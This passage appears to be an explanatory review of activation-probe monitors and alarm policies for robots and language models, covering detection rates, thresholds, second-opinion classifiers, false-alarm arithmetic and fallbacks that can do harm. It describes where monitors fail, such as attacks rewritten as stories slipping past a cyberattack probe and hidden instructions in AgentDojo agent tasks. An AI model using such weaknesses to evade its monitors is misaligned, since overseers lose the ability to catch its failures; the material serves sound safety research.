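UNISafe halved the failures and still completed more tasks than the unfiltered robot. The version in the last row had slightly fewer failures, but it often prevented the robot from finishing. The researchers also replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower on a real robot arm playing Jenga. UNISafe again had fewer failures than the filter for known failures.

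A 20% failure rate is still far above one in 10,000. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee for the filter as a whole, and they assume the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and meets no unknown disturbances. Their fallback also learned to act inside the world model whose predictions are in doubt. Acting early reduces this problem, but if the world model is wrong about a familiar state, the alarm and the fallback may both fail. The networks can also disagree only about what will happen next, not about whether the classifier is right. In the vault example, if they all correctly predict a closed door and a quiet building, their agreement gives no warning that the closed-door probe is misreading the vault.

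### A good signal with no safe response

An accurate detector is of little use if the robot has no good way to respond to an alarm. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) studied OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced its successes from 57 to 17 out of 100 attempts. A linear probe on the model's activations then distinguished the steps shortly before a failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. Another signal, how much the model's proposed actions differed across slightly shifted copies of an image, had an AUROC of 0.496, about chance.

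Here the probe is the alarm. When Mahato and Ren set its threshold using undisturbed attempts, it still raised an average of 3.32 warnings per undisturbed attempt. Some may have been justified, since 43 of the 100 undisturbed attempts failed. But a robot that handed over control three times per task could not work normally. On attempts with a shaking camera, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.689. Even the figure of 0.972 may be optimistic, because training and testing used the same tasks and starting positions.

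Mahato and Ren also tried simple responses, such as sending a dummy action, repeating the last action, or ending the attempt. None of these is a tested fallback, and they don't claim otherwise. With the image partly covered, the probe's AUROC was 0.815 when warnings triggered dummy actions and 0.740 when they triggered repeated ones. It probably dropped because each response changes what happens next, so the probe is then applied to situations unlike those it was trained on. The vault company should therefore test its detector with the fallback switched on.

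### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger classifier

When a probe on a language model gives a doubtful reading, the system can have a separate language model check the same conversation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm. The probes used about a millionth of the computation that separate language models needed for the same task. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%.

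Neither is good enough to block users directly. But a wrongly flagged conversation does much less harm if it only triggers another check, so developers can lower the threshold and catch more true cases. McKenzie and colleagues send the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median to a language model, then average the probe's score with the language model's. For a given amount of compute, this worked better than using the probe or the language model alone. It helped even when the language model was weaker than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

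Sending readings near the median for a second opinion suits the test data, in which half of the conversations are high-stakes. But if only one reading in 10,000 is wrong, the readings near the median are ordinary, and the company would use its second opinions on them.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* uses two thresholds instead. Its probe detects requests for help with cyberattacks. The system accepts requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and passes the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. Some combinations of the probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of its cost. Google DeepMind has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

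The error measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because almost all traffic is ordinary. A false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity weighs less than a missed attack, because developers can tolerate an occasional one.

When Gemini rewrote attacks as stories, the selected probe on its own missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Flash can't correct the probe's most confident misses, because it never receives them. Hybrid Back-Off relies on its second signal when activations are unfamiliar, so it might refer some of these cases, but not those with familiar activations.

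### From a score to an alarm rule

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a probe with a good AUROC can still fail as an alarm. One test used AgentDojo, a collection of tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that an AI agent reads. The agent attempted each case ten times, and a probe tried to predict which attempts would carry out the attacker's instructions. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but when Gao set the threshold so that at most 5% of cases should produce a false alarm, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

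For example, suppose 8 of 100 safe cases score higher than every unsafe case, and the other 92 score lower than every unsafe case. The AUROC is 0.92. But if the company can tolerate false alarms on at most five of the safe cases, it has to set the threshold above all the unsafe scores, and the detector catches no unsafe cases.

Gao treats the AgentDojo result as insufficiently supported because it had fewer than the 40 unsafe cases he had planned to require. On two other benchmarks, monitors that combined activations with visible information did better, catching 64% and 72% of unsafe cases at the 5% setting. However, on AgentDojo, thresholds meant to produce a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on new cases.

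The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of checks. If each check has a false-alarm rate of 5% and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over ten checks and 64% over twenty. The vault company therefore has to decide whether its limit applies to each reading or to each plan.

Gao calculates that the vault company needs at least 59 independent safe examples to show with 95% confidence that false alarms affect at most 5% of cases, and 299 for a limit of 1%. The company can easily collect safe examples but not known failures, so its false-alarm rate is much easier to establish than its catch rate. One of Gao's benchmarks had only 23 independent safe examples for calibration, so his procedure did not set a threshold.

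### One real failure in 106 alarms

When failures are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose the vault probe gives a million readings and 100 of them are wrong. The detector catches 95% of the wrong readings and raises a false alarm on 1% of the 999,900 correct ones. This gives 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about one alarm in 106 is real.

The detector lets 99% of readings through, and about one in 198,000 of those is wrong, compared with one in 10,000 without the detector. But if false alarms are independent and a plan needs 100 readings, only about 37% of good plans will finish without an alarm. False alarms that come in clusters would interrupt fewer plans.

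The guards would find the workload harder to accept. At one reading per second, a million readings take 11.6 days, and an alarm sounds about every 99 seconds. If each inspection takes five minutes, the company needs three guards on duty around the clock, and they will find nothing wrong in more than 99% of inspections. They may well stop looking carefully. If they dismiss one alarm in ten without checking, they catch about 86 failures instead of 95, and the number missed almost triples.

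### When the response does harm

False alarms can do harm as well as waste time if the fallback can damage something that was working. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave language models multi-step arithmetic problems and planted a wrong result in an earlier step. Linear probes detected the planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model versions. But among the problems with planted errors, the same probes could not predict which final answers would go wrong as a result, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. A correct alarm about a planted error therefore did not show that the answer needed fixing.

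Goel and colleagues then let the probe trigger three kinds of response. Regenerating the earlier step made correct answers wrong nearly as often as it fixed wrong ones. The models solved only about a quarter of even the undisturbed problems, so a regenerated step could easily contain a new mistake. Asking the model to check its work had no clear benefit. According to the paper's abstract, it made about as many correct answers wrong as it fixed, but according to the results section, it did neither.

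The best response to an alarm was to generate several continuations and keep the one with the least error-like probe score. On Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected four wrong answers and made no correct answers wrong, though on another model it made one correct answer wrong. Four corrections are weak evidence, because a method equally likely to correct an answer or make it wrong would produce four corrections in a row one time in 16. The method also used about ten times as much compute, and it relies on the probe to choose the answer, so if the probe is wrong, it may select a wrong answer that the probe scores as least error-like.

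Regenerating the earlier step also reduced the share of problems with planted errors on which the probe fired from at least 96% to between 32% and 39%, but it did not make the answers more accurate. The vault company should therefore not assume that the fallback has worked just because the alarm stops.

These results matter more when real failures are rare. Suppose every missed failure harms the vault, and the fallback causes or fails to prevent harm in 1% of alarms. The table gives the results for a million readings. In the last row, a stronger classifier checks every alarm before the fallback acts, and it confirms 95% of real alarms and 1% of false ones.

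| | Alarms that reach the fallback | Missed failures | Total harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Detector | 10,094 | 5 | 106 |
| Detector and stronger classifier | 190 | 10 | 12 |

Used alone, the detector would leave the company slightly worse off than having no detector, even though it catches 95% of failures. It would help only if the fallback went wrong in less than 0.94% of alarms. With the second check, the detector helps as long as the fallback goes wrong in less than about 47% of alarms, and the guards would have only about 16 alarms a day to inspect. These figures assume that the classifier's mistakes are independent of the detector's, and that the building can safely wait while the classifier runs.
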